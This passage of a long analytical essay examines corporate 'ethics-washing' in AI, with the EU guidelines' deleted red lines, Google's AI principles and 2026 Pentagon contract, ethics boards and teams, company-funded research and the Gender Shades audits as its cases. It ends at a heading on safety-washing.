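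Wagner criticised the European Commission as well as companies. The Commission was preparing ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asked why it did not simply apply the Charter itself. People would not be able to enforce the guidelines in court. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying when it would introduce them, so he expected it to act only after companies had violated people's rights often and publicly.

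*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) reports that only four of the 52 people in the expert group that produced the guidelines were ethicists. One member of the group, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was responsible for proposing "red lines" that AI applications should never cross. Industry representatives who wanted a more positive document removed them. In slides for a European Parliament panel in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) complained that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry dominated the text. When the Commission published the guidelines in April, he called them a compromise he was "not proud" of, but also "the best in the world on the subject", in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. In an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the phrase "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" because only people can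 be trustworthy.

Other evidence supports his account of the red lines. Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate in the group, said in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, writing in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), cites researchers who recorded corporate participants insisting that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document". A section on long-term risks, including the danger of extremely intelligent machines, was also cut from the final text, so fear of future AI can hardly have displaced concern about present harms here.

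It is less clear whether the guidelines delayed regulation. Häggström (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some of the drafting, shared his view that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time". Others were more positive. The European think tank cep, in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, welcomed the document as a useful first step and thought its checklist would help developers, but wanted concrete examples. The digital-rights group Access Now, in *Algorithmic accountability*, urged the Commission to settle Europe's red lines next. Two years later, the Commission proposed binding bans on a few uses of AI in the AI Act. Metzinger's testimony is therefore good evidence that industry weakened the guidelines, but it cannot show whether the law would have come sooner without them.

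Also in 2019, the philosopher Luciano Floridi listed five unethical practices in digital ethics. Companies might pick principles that suit what they already do (ethics shopping), make themselves look more ethical than they are (ethics bluewashing), or use ethics to delay or avoid good laws (ethics lobbying). They might also move questionable work to places with weaker rules (ethics dumping), or do less ethical work where they expect little return (ethics shirking). Floridi treated looking ethical and avoiding laws as separate practices, but Green combined them two years later, defining ethics-washing as the use of ethical language to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions.

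Green compares the deleted red lines to omissions from a 1970s meeting at Asilomar in California, held by biologists who feared public control of genetic engineering. They kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and presented the remaining questions as technical ones that only biologists could answer.

### Three conditions

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and places women below equally qualified men. The company publishes a fairness charter but does not change the program. When legislators consider a bill to require audits, the company shows them the charter, and they drop the bill. This is a clear case of ethics-washing because the company makes a public ethical claim, does not change its conduct to match, and faces less scrutiny or regulation.

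Without the charter, the company would be selling a discriminatory product but not ethics-washing. If it had fixed the program, the charter would be true. If the legislators had passed the bill anyway, the charter would have been a failed attempt at ethics-washing.

It can be hard to tell whether conduct matches a claim. Green cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which shared broad principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy. A company that promises only to "value fairness" can defend almost anything it does. A more reasonable test is what the audience would have taken the promise to mean. Legislators who saw the charter would have expected the company at least to check whether its program treated women worse.

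It is even harder to show that a claim reduced scrutiny, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without it. Green cites researchers who studied ethics work in Silicon Valley and found that people at ethics events there routinely described ethics as self-regulation needed to hold off government rules. This is good evidence of a motive, but not evidence that any government held back as a result.

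### Whether intent is necessary

ACT Wiki's *Ethics washing*, a page for corporate treasurers, defines the term as overstating ethical concerns and actions, potentially with "the effect - or intention" of delaying laws. The distinction between effect and intention matters because a company can mislead legislators unintentionally, or try to mislead them and fail.

One argument for requiring intent is that "washing" is an accusation of dishonesty, which seems unfair to make against people who believed what they said. But a woman whom the program rejects is no better off if the company was sincere. Outsiders can also rarely prove what executives were thinking, and intentions may differ within a large company, where publicity staff may want to deflect criticism while engineers want to repair the program. Bietti considers it unhelpful to focus on the intentions of people who do ethics work for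 companies. She would ask instead whether they can question what their employer wants.

A sensible middle position would borrow from the law of negligence. A company would be ethics-washing if it kept using a claim after it knew, or could easily have found out, that its conduct did not match, even if it never planned to deceive anyone. The hiring company would have an excuse in its first month, before anyone has checked the results, but not after its own engineers report that the program ranks women lower. Regulators should act on the effect whether or not anyone is to blame.

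### Similar practices

Ethics-washing is easy to confuse with several other things the same company might do.

| Practice | What the hiring company would do |
|---|---|
| Greenwashing | Claim that its data centre runs on wind power when it burns gas |
| AI-washing | Claim that AI ranks the applicants when clerks do it by hand |
| Ethics shopping | Search several fairness codes for one that its program already satisfies |
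| Regulatory capture | Persuade legislators to adopt an audit rule that its own lawyers wrote |
| Sincere failure | Spend a year trying to repair the program, fail, and publish the results |

These practices can overlap. A company might shop for a convenient code, advertise it to avoid regulation, and then help to write the weak law that eventually passes. But regulatory capture doesn't require an ethical claim, because a company can also win favourable rules by arguing about jobs or competition with China. "Ethics shopping" also has an older meaning: the EU's advisory group on ethics, which Wagner cites, used it in 2018 for companies that move their work to countries with lower standards. Floridi would call this ethics dumping.

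In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) apply the term to false denials of AI use as well as false boasts about it. A health insurer that secretly lets an algorithm reject claims would be AI-washing if it said that people made the decisions. It would also be ethics-washing if it put off an investigation by presenting the supposedly human decisions as proof of its compassion.

A sincere failure can turn into ethics-washing. As long as the hiring company publishes its disappointing results, anyone can see that the program is still unfair, so scrutiny does not decrease. If it stops publishing them but keeps advertising its commitment to fairness, it is using a claim it knows to be false.

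### Four harder cases

Suppose the hiring company employs a team of five who sincerely try to make the program fair but have no power to delay a release. If the company presents the team to legislators as a reason not to require audits, and the program stays the same, the company is ethics-washing even though the team is not. It would not be ethics-washing if it never mentioned the team in public, because it would have made no claim, even if the team achieved nothing. A new team may need time to gain influence, so a critic should also be able to say how long the program can go unchanged before the charge applies.

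A promise made for cynical reasons can be better than a sincere one, and it is not ethics-washing if the company's conduct matches it. Suppose a chief executive cares nothing about fairness but fears a boycott, so the company promises equal treatment in its contracts and agrees to refund customers if an independent audit finds that its program favours men. The company then repairs the program to avoid paying refunds. The public could still be worse off if legislators dropped a stricter law in return, but Floridi's term "ethics lobbying" would describe that better.

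A promise that a company keeps only until it becomes costly is harder to judge. Say a company promises never to score applicants' faces in video interviews, and legislators shelve a plan to ban the practice. Three years later, a rival wins customers by scoring faces, and the company starts doing it too. If it leaves the old promise on its website, it is ethics-washing from that day. If it announces the change first, it has broken the promise openly, and legislators can return to the ban. But it has gained three years without a law, and if it expected all along to drop the promise under pressure, it was using the promise to delay one. Green describes how Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone project after its employees objected, adopted AI principles, and several years later pursued new defence contracts. Those events alone do not show what Google intended at the start.

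Finally, a company may do real work on a minor harm while a major one continues. Suppose the hiring company fixes a fault that made its program misread accented names, but the program still ranks women lower. The company can truthfully announce the repair, but it misleads people if it cites the repair as proof that the program is fair. Bietti's real example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts who rule on disputed posts. She accepts that the board may make these decisions more open, but argues that it draws attention away from the algorithms that choose what users see. Like the distraction argument, this claim needs evidence that scrutiny of the larger problem fell, and Bietti offers only a plausible case that it would.

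A charge of ethics-washing should depend on whether the company claimed more than its work had achieved, not on whether it worked on the wrong problem. The two research communities disagree about which harms are the major ones, so under the second test each could accuse the other's allies at will.

### Why empty claims survive

An empty claim can be profitable even when everyone in the company would prefer to be honest. Suppose a claim costs the company 1, in salaries and printing, and saves it 4 by keeping investigators away, for a gain of 3. If a regulator penalizes empty claims by 8 with a probability of 0.5, the penalty averages 4 per claim, so the company expects to lose 1 and no longer has a financial motive to make the claim. If the probability is only 0.25, the penalty averages 2, and the company still gains 1 on average. With a penalty of 8, the regulator has to catch more than three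 in eight empty claims to make them unprofitable.

Vague principles make the probability of catching an offender low. An investigator can check whether a company kept a promise to give equally qualified men and women equal scores, but can hardly prove that it failed to "value fairness". A regulator that cannot catch more offenders could instead raise the penalty, to more than 12 if it catches one in four.

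Penalising empty claims does not by itself improve the product. Suppose repairing the hiring program costs 6 and lets the company honestly make the same claim, which still costs 1 and brings in 4.

| Situation | Say nothing, repair nothing | Make an empty claim | Repair the program and say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Empty claims cost 4 on average | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| An unfair program also costs 4 on average | −4 | −5 | −3 |
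| Critics punish honest claims as heavily as empty ones | −4 | −5 | −7 |

In the second row, the company's best choice is to keep quiet and go on selling an unfair program. It repairs the program only in the third row, when the law penalises the discrimination itself. In the last row, critics treat every ethical claim as a lie, and silence is again the company's best choice.

The numbers are invented, but companies do keep silent for this reason. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had persuaded their employers to spend more on fairness and related problems. All 16 mentioned the fear of bad press, while good press seemed to matter little. But one participant's company was so afraid of criticism that it would neither discuss its work on responsible AI nor do anything that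 might make the work visible. Interviews with 16 people, many of them found through personal contacts and social media, cannot show how common this is, but the example shows that careless accusations do harm.

Customers may not punish exaggeration much either. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla asked 401 Americans to read about a fictional health insurer whose coverage turned out worse than they had hoped. The insurer either claimed to use AI or denied it, and participants later learned whether this was true. People who learned that it had secretly used AI judged it more harshly than those who read an honest denial. But people who learned that it had falsely claimed to use AI judged it no more harshly than those who read a true claim. The researchers had expected this, because customers hear so many exaggerated claims about AI. The experiment did not test false claims about ethics, which might provoke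 more anger because a lie about fairness seems worse than a lie about software.

### Ethics bashing and the case for politics

Some critics have dismissed ethics itself because companies have misused its language. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) calls this "ethics bashing". At a 2018 conference, for example, the human rights expert Philip Alston joked that he wanted to "strangle ethics".

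In her longer 2021 article, Bietti identifies three mistakes behind the attitude. Critics separate ethics from law as though legislators could write laws without moral judgements. They treat moral argument as merely self-interested politics, although condemning a company for ethics-washing is itself a moral argument. They also contrast ethics with justice, although moral philosophers study justice.

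Bietti concludes that many corporate ethics programmes are a façade, largely because the employer decides which questions its philosophers may ask. For example, a philosopher might be free to point out that a facial recognition system makes more errors on Black faces, but not to ask whether the police should have it.

Her argument is convincing against people who reject moral reasoning altogether, but less so against Paul Nemitz, whom she also criticises. He asked which AI problems society could safely leave to ethics and which needed enforceable, democratically made rules. Someone can accept that every law rests on moral judgements and still prefer a law enforced by fines to a charter without them.

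Part of the dispute is about the word "ethics", and the two sides could have agreed about what companies were doing while disagreeing about whether to call it that. In 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on controversial products. Some researchers replied that he had overlooked many people in the field who exposed and resisted harm. Others who did such work, including the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, answered that many of them had never called it "ethical AI".

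Green wants critics to talk openly about politics. *Technology Ethics in Action* summarises his second article in the issue as arguing for "an explicit embrace of politics instead of ethics" in data science. Broad principles hide conflicts of interest. An employer and a rejected applicant can both support fairness, but the employer may want a cheap program and the applicant a right to appeal, and no list of principles will decide between them. In a related argument, Gijs van Maanen's 2022 essay on ethics-washing said that the usual focus on principles, theories and dilemmas helped explain why powerful companies could misuse ethics so easily. He wanted ethicists to start with detailed questions about a particular situation, including who holds power in it, and to learn from comparable cases.

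This approach makes it harder for a company to agree with its critics in general terms without giving anything up. But companies can also make an empty show of political participation. Green notes that Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by technology companies, in 2020 because it did not find that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. Politics also still needs ethics, since the applicant has to explain why she deserves an appeal. Green agrees that moral philosophy has much to offer and warns critics against surrendering it to the companies.

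### What would refute the charge

A charge that would fit anything a company did can't distinguish the best company from the worst. Critics can call a company indifferent if it has no ethics policy, and accuse it of ethics-washing if it publishes one or hires a team to enforce it. If it then supports a law, they can suspect it of seeking regulatory capture. Each of these suspicions may be right about some company.

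Bietti argues that company ethics can be harmful even when people carry it out in good faith and it does some good, because it may narrow the public's idea of what else is possible. This could be true, but to keep the argument from applying to everything, she would have to name an alternative that people stopped considering and show that the company's work was the reason.

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and found that only 16 used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, "ethics" appeared seven times, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times. They took this as a sign of "significant ethics washing", but left it to later research to compare the company's language with its conduct. Rarely mentioning ethics is weak evidence that a company hides behind ethical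 language. If frequent use of the word would also have counted as ethics-washing, no choice of words could have cleared OpenAI. The counts do support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI preferred to describe its responsibilities in terms of safety. They may also be a reason to look for safety-washing, which means presenting work as making AI safer when it does little or nothing to make it so, but establishing that would require evidence about conduct.

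Wagner offers a better starting point. He lists six minimum requirements for taking a company's or government's ethical programme seriously:

- It involves everyone with a stake in the technology early and regularly.
- Somebody independent oversees it from outside.
- It makes clear how and why it reached its decisions.
- Its standards are stable, and it can justify choosing them over others.
- It does not use ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights.
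- It explains how its commitments relate to the law and what happens when they conflict.

A programme that meets these requirements is much harder to dismiss, but most of the requirements concern procedure. The hiring company could consult women's groups, explain every decision and keep selling the same software. A full defence would also need evidence about results.

If audits from before and after the charter showed that women now receive the same scores as equally qualified men, they would refute the claim that the company's conduct had not changed, whatever its motives. Records of a delayed release or a lost sale would show that the company followed the charter even when it was expensive to do so. Letters from the company to legislators in favour of compulsory audits would be evidence against the claim that it was using its charter to avoid them, especially if the audits covered its most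 profitable product. Critics would also have to say beforehand which of these results would change their minds.

The company holds most of this evidence, and its refusal to release it is a fair reason for suspicion but not proof, because a company may have other reasons for secrecy. One person interviewed by Wang and colleagues pointed out that even a weak lawsuit can expose embarrassing documents. An independent auditor could settle many such disputes by examining the records in confidence and publishing only whether the company had kept its promise.

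## Ethics boards, ethics teams and company-funded research

Many technology companies responded to the scandals of the late 2010s by setting up their own ways of judging their conduct rather than opening their records to auditors. They published principles, appointed advisory boards, hired ethics teams and gave grants to university researchers. How much power any of these had became clear only when good advice threatened a contract or a launch date.

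### Google's AI principles

Project Maven, the Pentagon drone project that Google abandoned in 2018, used AI to analyse footage. Kelleher (2018) recounts in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees petitioned against the work in April and dozens resigned in May. Days after Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, its chief executive Sundar Pichai published seven AI principles. Google called them "concrete standards" that would "actively govern" its research and products.

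Most of the principles were broad, such as a promise to be socially beneficial, but a list at the end was more specific. Google said it would not build technology whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance tools that violated international norms, or anything whose purpose broke international law or human rights. It would also avoid technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It would keep working with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity and recruitment.

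CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how Google would be held accountable if it broke the principles. The principles still seem to have affected at least one large decision. In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required government certifications, so it may have given up less than the contract's value suggests.

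In February 2025, Google removed the whole list. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google had replaced it with a commitment to "responsible development and deployment", with human oversight. Google's *Responsible AI*, a post announcing the new principles, said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should win. The post did not mention weapons or surveillance.

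Google kept weighing benefits against risks but applied this test to everything. Under the 2018 list, an engineer who objected to a targeting system could point to a rule against it. Since February 2025, she has had to persuade her managers that the risks outweigh the benefits, which may include a large contract. Google was also only partly open about the change. Anyone could compare the old text with the new, but Google left it to journalists to tell the public which promises it had dropped.

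#### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work. On the same day, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). Their main argument, as reported in Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026), was that Google could not monitor how the military used its models on classified work.

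The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports the terms from an unnamed source who spoke to The Information. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring such wording. Google replied that it had only extended an existing agreement and still opposed both uses.

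The deal might have been possible even under the 2018 list. A general chatbot's principal purpose is not to injure people, so Google could have argued that the ban on weapons did not apply. But the list would have given the protesters a public promise to cite against the company and a reason to demand stronger terms on surveillance.

Several employees left. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's departure in June, and *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) relayed a BBC report of resignations from Google DeepMind in October. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had fought the contract from inside, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Google (2026) says in its annual report on responsible AI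 that it updated them in 2025. Hassabis may have meant that they had not changed since that update.

Staff protest was the only real means of enforcing the principles, and it had become weaker. About 4,000 employees signed the 2018 petition, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), and Google gave up the drone work. Far fewer signed in 2026, so Google had less to fear from its staff. It also had more to lose by refusing such work, because OpenAI and xAI already had classified contracts.

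### Advisory boards

Google's external ethics council lasted nine days. On 26 March 2019, the company announced eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to meet four times a year and give advice, but had no power to block a product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and one member gave up his seat. On 4 April, Google dissolved the council, saying that it could not work as planned "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

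The council never met, so nobody learned whether Google would have followed its advice on a profitable product. Green observes that company ethics boards generally cannot veto projects. They may still have some influence, as the board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, seems to have had. In 2019, Axon's board of outside experts advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022, a majority of the board opposed even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

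The Axon board succeeded only when the company was willing to listen or when the board embarrassed it. A board can also put pressure on a company by resigning, but only once. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition.

### Ethics teams

An ethics team sees more of a company than an ethics board does because its members work there every day, but they also depend on the company for their jobs.

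#### The dispute over *Stochastic Parrots*

In 2020, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper with co-authors. The paper warned that large language models used a lot of energy and absorbed racist and sexist language from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and that readers could mistake their fluent output for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

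Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account. Gebru had submitted the paper for internal approval a day before the deadline, although Google wanted two weeks for review. The reviewers found that the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. Google refused and treated her message as a resignation.

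Gebru said Google had fired her. By her account, she had offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, but the company cut off her access immediately, citing an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minority staff. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said Google's reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive company information but never for the quality of the literature review. FAccT's independent reviewers accepted *Stochastic Parrots*, though the draft could still have missed relevant research.

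Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned and whether the criticisms of the paper were fair, but both accept that managers outside her team could stop its members from publishing a paper about technology that Google sells. This power mattered more than the details of one review, because other researchers at the company now knew it might be used against them.

More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter. Pichai apologised that Gebru's departure had led some employees to question their place at Google, but did not say the decision was wrong. In February 2021, Google finished an internal inquiry, kept the findings private and promised to handle sensitive departures differently.

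Google fired Mitchell the same day. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's treatment. According to news reports, she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Both accounts could be true, since someone might break a security rule while gathering evidence of mistreatment. Without the records, outsiders cannot tell whether Google would have fired another manager for the same thing.

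#### Microsoft's cuts

The conflict at Microsoft was about how quickly to add OpenAI's models to its products. Its ethics and society team helped designers and engineers put the company's AI principles into practice. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020, that a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and that Microsoft had since laid off the rest. In a recording of a meeting about the reorganisation, a vice president told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

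The team had also warned that Microsoft's image generator could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods. It suggested blocking the artists' names from users' requests, but employees told Platformer that Microsoft began public testing without doing so. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address such concerns.

Microsoft responded to the report by saying that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which sets its internal rules, and had hired more people for this work in its product teams. That May, it said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time. These numbers make it hard to claim that Microsoft had given up on ethics, but they do not show whether the remaining staff could delay a product, especially if they reported to the managers who wanted to launch it.

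#### What ethics workers say

Disputes that reach the newspapers may be unusual. Two interview studies give a better idea of ordinary work in such teams.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people from well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most were "ethics owners", whose jobs made them responsible for some part of the company's ethics. Three beliefs shaped their work: that technology can solve social problems, that the most talented engineers are the right people to solve them, and that the market rewards the best solutions. An ethics owner who needs engineers' cooperation has to accept much of this thinking. She might offer them a program that measures bias because they will use it, even if the real question is whether the company should sell the product at all.

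Metcalf and colleagues also point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Outsiders therefore hear about an ethics team's defeats more often than its successes, and probably underestimate what these teams achieve.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current and former ethics workers at technology companies. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Ali and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google Research, found three main obstacles:

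- **Launches came first.** Product managers controlled the time and money, and often consulted ethics workers just before a launch, when changes were hardest to make.
- **Ethics was hard to measure.** Companies rewarded staff for revenue or numbers of users. Engineers who received a tool for testing fairness asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and nobody could tell them.
- **Teams kept changing.** One intern had three bosses in three months. Each reorganisation could break up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on.

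Most colleagues were friendly, but ethics workers rarely had the authority to insist on anything. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told engineers that she was there to help them make a better product. Another left his company because he would have had to report any problem near a launch without protection. Interviewees thought the risk of speaking out was greatest for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Gebru.

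Many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted refused to talk, often because of confidentiality agreements, so the sample may be unrepresentative. Those who talked may have been unusually frustrated, or the most frustrated may have been too frightened to take part. Of six product managers at large technology companies who answered a question about AI ethics teams, only one knew of such a team at their company, which suggests that the teams were isolated.

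A few interviewees described a better system, in which their companies required an assessment of each product early in its development and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. A product team then cannot simply ignore an ethics worker it finds annoying. Ali and colleagues reject the idea that ethics work is only ethics-washing, because determined individuals did sometimes change products. But a company overstates what it has done if it advertises its principles while relying on those individuals' charm and persistence to get results.

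#### Teams in 2025 and 2026

Since then, companies have moved more of this work into product teams and software. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to the generative AI group. In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of new features. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones.

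In early 2024, Google moved most of its Responsible Innovation team, which had reviewed new AI projects, into its trust and safety department. In February 2026, executives from that department and DeepMind introduced the company's annual report on such work in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). In the report, Google describes responsible development as "fully embedded" in product development and says it combines automated tests with expert oversight.

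Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted early involvement, but a reviewer inside a product team may find it harder to oppose a launch. Automatic checks treat every product team alike but can only look for problems that somebody anticipated. A company could answer much of this criticism by publishing how many launches its reviewers have stopped or delayed, and who can overrule them.

### Research that companies pay for

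University researchers do not need a product manager's permission to publish, but many take money from the companies they study. They may also join bodies those companies fund.

#### The Partnership on AI

Rodrigo Ochigame's 2019 attack on "ethical AI" drew partly on his experience in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. He distinguished between voluntary ethical principles, moderate laws that require technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban a technology. He argued that companies supported the first two to avoid the third. A company that sells facial recognition to the police, for example, might gladly accept a duty to test it for bias, since the alternative could be a ban on those sales.

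*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) quotes an account of the Partnership on AI, whose founders included Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon. According to that account, the non-profit members had no power, and the presence of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union mostly made the companies look respectable. Access Now gave a similar reason for resigning from the partnership in 2020.

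Even so, a few of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed valued the partnership's AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, because it helped them persuade their employers to take risks seriously. A company-backed body can therefore help critics inside companies even if it cannot restrain its members.

#### Counting grants

Abdalla and Abdalla also tried to measure how far companies fund the researchers who might criticise them. They looked up every permanent or tenure-track research professor in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and recorded whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies.

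| Computer scientists at the four universities | Company funding | None found | Unknown | Funded, of those known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The 58% for ethics researchers leaves out the 16 people whose funding could not be established. The share would be 39% if none of them had company money and 71% if all of them did. The share for AI researchers in general is also 58%, so the figures give no sign that companies paid special attention to ethics researchers. Companies may simply fund AI researchers, some of whom also write about ethics.

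When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support for graduate study, the share of ethics researchers with a financial link rose to 32 of the 33 they could classify. This measure counts a student internship the same as a large research grant, and their sample leaves out the lawyers, philosophers and sociologists who do much of the work in AI ethics.

They also found that ten of 17 opinion articles on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with company ties. From 2015 to 2019, every ethics workshop but one at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser with ties to a large technology company. The exception was about finance and featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

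#### The comparison with tobacco

The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists. In 1954, American cigarette makers promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with those who protect public health. They then funded a lot of research, much of it good, but steered money away from studying the dangers of smoking and towards other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

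Abdalla and Abdalla admit the comparison is imperfect. It is much easier to show that cigarettes kill people than that a recommendation algorithm damages democracy, and most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Researchers may also need a company's cooperation to study its systems. Above all, historians know what cigarette makers intended because lawsuits forced them to release their internal documents. No such collection exists for AI companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim the companies meant to corrupt anyone. They argue that money can influence researchers even if nobody plans it, because people who need grants learn which questions get funded.

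Their counts show an opportunity for influence, but they did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero made that comparison for tobacco in 1998, using 106 review articles on passive smoking. They found that 94% of reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. A similar study of AI ethics might compare how often funded and unfunded researchers recommend banning a product instead of adjusting it.

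Google has made the same argument about influence against one of its critics. Abdalla and Abdalla note that it dismissed the Campaign for Accountability's work because the group received money from Oracle, a Google rival.

Newer studies measure companies' part in research more broadly. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), by Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues, found that industry's presence among authors in natural language processing grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) found that most AI companies published little or nothing on responsible AI. Neither study updates the count of grants to ethics researchers, so the best-known figures on those grants are more than six years old.

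### What outside publication changed

The clearest evidence that criticism can improve a product comes from a published audit. *Gender Shades* named the three companies whose programs it tested. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini used the same set of photographs to retest those companies' programs and to test programs from two other companies. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

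| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in *Gender Shades* released new versions of their software, which made far fewer errors. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did worse than any of these. Amazon objected that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version of its software and had tested how it classified faces, not how it matched them to identities.

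The publicity probably had an effect, since all three named companies made large improvements in little more than a year, with the greatest gains for the group that *Gender Shades* had drawn attention to. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is imperfect, though, because nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they might have improved as well. The named companies may also have already planned some of the changes, or tuned their programs to do well on this particular set of photographs.

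An internal team could have run the same test, but it usually could not have published the companies' names and error rates side by side, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Customers and rivals can read a published table, whereas a product manager can postpone a private warning until after the launch. Metcalf and colleagues claim that companies do not fix biases their own researchers find until somebody challenges them in public, and cite *Gender Shades* as an example. But Buolamwini and Gebru tested the programs from outside, so their results cannot show what the companies already knew.

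Publication also helps ethics workers inside companies. Six of the 16 practitioners whom Wang and colleagues interviewed stressed the value of having a list of other companies' public failures, and one called this the most effective argument. Ethics workers who cannot veto a launch can use such a list to show their managers what happened to a competitor.

A company's researchers can hold it to account in public, but only as long as it lets them publish. Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades*, which she co-wrote, criticised Microsoft and other companies. Two years later Google, by then her employer, tried to stop her from publishing *Stochastic Parrots* under its name.

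Outside researchers can test a product that anyone can buy, but not an unreleased model or a secret military system. They also cannot make a company address whether the police should use facial recognition at all, a question that lower error rates do not settle. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused some sales of the technology only in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

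## Safety-washing in benchmarks and voluntary commitments

Raji and Buolamwini could check Microsoft's progress on facial recognition because an error rate for darker-skinned women has a plain meaning. A company that calls its chatbot "safe" makes a much vaguer claim, because the word does not specify which danger the chatbot is safe from. AI ethics and AI safety researchers both accuse companies of safety-washing, and each group often applies the charge to work that the other considers worthwhile.

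### Opposite versions of the charge

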